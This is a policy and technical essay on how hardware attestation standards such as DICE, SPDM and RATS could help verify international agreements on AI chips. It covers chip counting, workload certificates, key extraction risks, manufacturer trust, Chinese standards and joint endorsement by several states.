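If a state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it. Several imperfect mechanisms could reach this together, provided no single trick defeats them all. But the state's loss depends on whether others believe the accusation. An operator could plausibly dismiss a failed check as a malfunction, since one H100 reported an unexplained measurement after a reboot.

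### The needs one by one

The table marks how far the standards meet each need that the proposals have in common.

| Need | What the standards supply | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | DICE certificates and an SPDM challenge | Met, as long as the key stays secret |
| Firmware state | Signed measurements and formats for approved values | Partly met |
| A count of all devices | Identities of the devices that respond | Unmet |
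| Workload records | Signatures and containers, but no agreed content | Unmet |
| Evidence that can be checked years later | Signed messages that anyone can store | Partly met |
| Confidentiality | Encrypted sessions and results without raw Evidence | Partly met |
| Trust anchors that rival states accept | Formats for certificates and lists of keys | Unmet |

**Device identity.** Many of the proposals need a register of AI chips, which could identify each chip by its DICE public key. Harack and colleagues also mention a much simpler method for registers that are updated only in person, in which inspectors put glitter glue on each chip and photograph the random pattern. The pattern would be hard to copy, and the method would cover older cards without a secure key, but it could not support remote checks.

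**Firmware state.** The formats are good, but the makers don't explain their measurements, which limits what an inspectorate can learn from them. The proposals also need assurance that the approved firmware was present the whole time. A single SPDM exchange can't supply this, because an operator could run the approved firmware for the inspection and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or attestation requests at random times with short deadlines. Random requests could use SPDM as it is, if the inspectorate had a fast and reliable connection to the card. The counter would require chipmakers to add hardware and the parties to agree how to report its value.

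**A count of all devices.** A hidden card sends no Evidence, so the count has to come from outside the attestation system. The most practical starting point is the factory. Suppose a chipmaker's verified production records list 100,000 cards delivered to one state, and the state has moved 1,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those cards. The chance that at least one is missing is about

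1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

Attestation would help with the second half of this check, because inspectors could confirm that each card they saw was the one on the list and not a relabelled substitute. It would not help with cards missing from the factory's records. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry out a large training run together.

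Baker and colleagues outline how AI chips could produce workload records. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it trains or runs a model, and where in memory the model and data will be. System software that secure boot keeps in place then compares the declaration with the actual code and data, tests whether the model meets the agreed rules, and signs a certificate.

The operator could delete the certificate of a forbidden job, so the inspectorate also needs proof that it has received every certificate. A chip could keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued. The inspectorate could also compare the card-hours recorded in the certificates with the total available. A data centre with 10,000 cards has 7.2 million card-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates account for 6.5 million, the missing 700,000 would be enough to run about 970 cards for the whole month.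 Repairs and idle time could also explain the gap, and the calculation works only if the count of cards is right.

A cluster that mixes altered and unaltered chips could defeat the scheme, because the altered ones would do work without recording it. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from its neighbours before exchanging data with them. The hardest step, recognising a model or its training data when the operator has disguised them, is still unsolved. A new EAT claim for workloads could standardise the certificate, but it would not help a chip identify what the operator has disguised.

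A signed SPDM transcript or EAT token is easy to store, but checking it years later also requires the old reference values, certificates and rules. An operator that extracts a card's key in 2030 can also use it to sign a report that appears to date from 2027. The inspectorate that handled the original case would notice that the report differed from its copy, but a state that had never received the original might not detect the forgery.

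The remedy is to send other states a hash of each piece of Evidence when it arrives. They learn nothing about the contents, but years later they can check that nobody has replaced the Evidence. Cankaya uses stored hashes in a similar way for network traffic. Inspectors can later apply better software to the old records, so a cheat would have to fool future tests as well as current ones. An IETF draft on Ruiloba Portilla's list might help. It covers registering signed statements about supply chains in a log that outsiders can check, but somebody would have to adapt it to attestation.

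**Confidentiality.** Ordinary attestation reveals firmware versions and settings, but not AI models or customers' data. Checking a workload is more intrusive. Harack and colleagues propose using two data centres, one in the inspected state and one on neutral territory, whose hardware both sides have checked. The first produces hashes of its work as it runs. The inspected state later sends the full data, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which confirms that the data matches the hashes, runs the inspecting state's secret tests, returns only the results and then deletes the data. Cankaya's proposal keeps confidential data in the building, even when it is encrypted, so the computers that do these checks sit inside the inspected data centre.

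Both designs need computers that neither side can use to spy on the other. Existing confidential computing only partly prevents such spying. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that very detailed measurements of a GPU's power use can reveal data even when confidential computing is on. An inspectorate that installed power meters to catch hidden workloads might therefore have to accept readings averaged over longer periods.

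### When the inspected state holds the hardware

Every mark in the table for attested evidence depends on the assumption that nobody has copied the device's key. The inspected state has the best opportunity to copy the key because it has physical possession of the cards.

In October 2025, the TEE.fail project, run by academics from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that current Intel and AMD processors use to attest protected environments. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for an environment that has no protection. The finding also affected NVIDIA's confidential computing, because a customer has to trust the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's. It did not show that anyone had extracted the GPU's own device key.

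Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA replied that physical controls on the building reduce the risk. It had already stated in a white paper, cited by Harack and colleagues, that confidential computing on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 is not intended to resist sophisticated physical attacks. These answers are of little help to an inspectorate, since the people guarding the servers work for the party under suspicion.

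The wider record of secure hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. They also interviewed hardware-security experts, who often recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor that also handles other tasks. The record of Apple's iPhone is more encouraging. People regularly broke its secure boot in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. However, iPhone owners rarely have the resources of a government laboratory, as the owner of chips covered by an AI agreement might.

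Updates can fix some flaws, but not those in a chip's permanent circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The inspectorate can revoke a stolen key only if it knows the key was stolen, and a state that had stolen one would not disclose the theft. Harack and colleagues suggest asking every card for a signature every few seconds, which would leave little time to tamper with it unnoticed. But a state with a copy of the key could sign the responses while the real card was on a laboratory bench. AI chips also fail often, so a missing response would not prove tampering.

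Physical monitoring would have to start before the operator is first alone with the card and continue from then on. Tamper-evident cases, cameras, guards and surprise inspections could all contribute. Harack and colleagues think most of these measures would reveal nothing about what a data centre computes, so the inspected state could accept them fairly easily. Attestation would still save a great deal of labour, because software would check the firmware of thousands of cards while inspectors watched the room and the cases.

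### When companies hold the root keys

Guarding the cards does not protect against a false certificate from the manufacturer. A few companies, most of them American, hold the top-level keys for today's leading AI chips. Huawei is the obvious Chinese counterpart. Baker and colleagues list it among the AI chip designers that have built or announced a form of confidential computing, but that does not establish which attestation format its chips use.

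The risk depends on which side the manufacturer is on. Suppose an American inspectorate checks a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. If the Chinese government could compel Huawei to certify false keys, the data centre could pass with forged Evidence. If it contained NVIDIA chips instead, the Americans would have less reason to worry about false passes, but China might fear that NVIDIA would revoke genuine certificates or help fabricate Evidence of a violation. A better standard would not remove either problem, because neither comes from the file format.

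The manufacturer usually also decides which firmware the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the manufacturer's signing key in the chip and transferring that authority to a body the inspectors trust. This would stop the manufacturer from secretly installing new firmware, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the circuits.

For those, states would have to take sample chips apart, and even that might not be enough. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers built a hidden weakness into a chip by changing only the chemical composition of some parts. Because this added no circuits, even an electron microscope could hardly detect it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for about three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

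An open root of trust such as Caliptra would make part of the design easier to review. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to confirm that the published component controls the chip, because a manufacturer could include it as a decoy.

### Chinese standards and the value of ISO status

Chinese companies take part in the bodies that develop RATS and SPDM, but none has a vote on Caliptra's design. China could therefore accept the RATS and SPDM messages as partly its own work but still object to Caliptra, the component that signs them.

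China also has its own trusted-computing standards. Its Trusted Cryptography Module does much the same job as a TPM but is built around the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4, which TPM 2.0 can also use. The 2021 national standard GB/T 40650 specifies a Trusted Platform Control Module that starts before the main processor, checks the start-up code and can prevent it from running, whereas a TPM only keeps a record.

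This active control could suit an agreement with a list of approved firmware, because the machine would not run any other firmware. A foreign inspectorate would still need Evidence showing that the module was present and which list it enforced. If a Chinese accelerator reported this in a purely national format, other states would need a separate program to read it. They could instead ask for SPDM messages with SM2 signatures, which would preserve China's choice of algorithms without requiring a separate program.

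ISO status would make it easier for governments to agree on the text of such a requirement. The national standards bodies of China and the United States belong to ISO, so neither government would be adopting the other's private specification. World Trade Organization members are also expected to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, which gives governments a reason to prefer the ISO edition of SPDM to a new national protocol.

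ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and ISO does not certify products itself. A country can vote for a standard without trusting any device built to it. Most importantly, the standard does not specify which root key an inspectorate should accept, although it defines how to send a certificate chain.

### Joint endorsement by several states

States could reduce their dependence on a single company by signing some of the statements themselves. They would need three kinds of joint document: a list of accepted root keys, a certificate for each card that inspectors had seen, and a list of approved firmware. The existing formats can carry all three.

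Baker and colleagues propose a way to create the approved measurements without publishing the firmware. The two states would jointly simulate a correct start-up on a computer that kept the code confidential, and record the resulting hashes. Neither would have to accept the chipmaker's list. But they would first need a smaller computer that both trusted with the code, so the trust problem would remain.

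The voting rule would be contentious. Suppose five states belong to the agreement. If all five must sign, any one of them can delay an urgent update. If three signatures are enough, two states may have to accept cards or firmware they distrust. A compromise might require unanimity for new root keys, which change rarely, and a majority for firmware updates, with a right to demand an inspection afterwards.

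Manufacturers would also have to let inspectors from each side watch the chips create their keys. Harack and colleagues expect leading chip designers and factories, and their home governments, to strongly resist such access because it could expose trade secrets. The parties would need a rule for a state that left the agreement, since it could otherwise withdraw its signatures and make compliant cards look suspect.

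Joint endorsement would be easier for a small monitoring device than for an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that laboratories can reliably image simple chips with a single layer and larger features. Teams from rival states could design such a device together, as American and Soviet scientists did for nuclear verification. They could publish the design and offer rewards for finding flaws. Each side could then take devices at random from a shared stock and dismantle them. The device could use DICE certificates and SPDM messages to identify itself and its firmware to inspectors from either state, while the AI chip beside it remained untrusted.

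The millions of AI chips already in use would be much harder to bring into such a system. Their factories created the chips' keys without witnesses from rival states, so nobody could rule out copies of those keys. The parties would have to monitor these chips with separate equipment until operators retired them.
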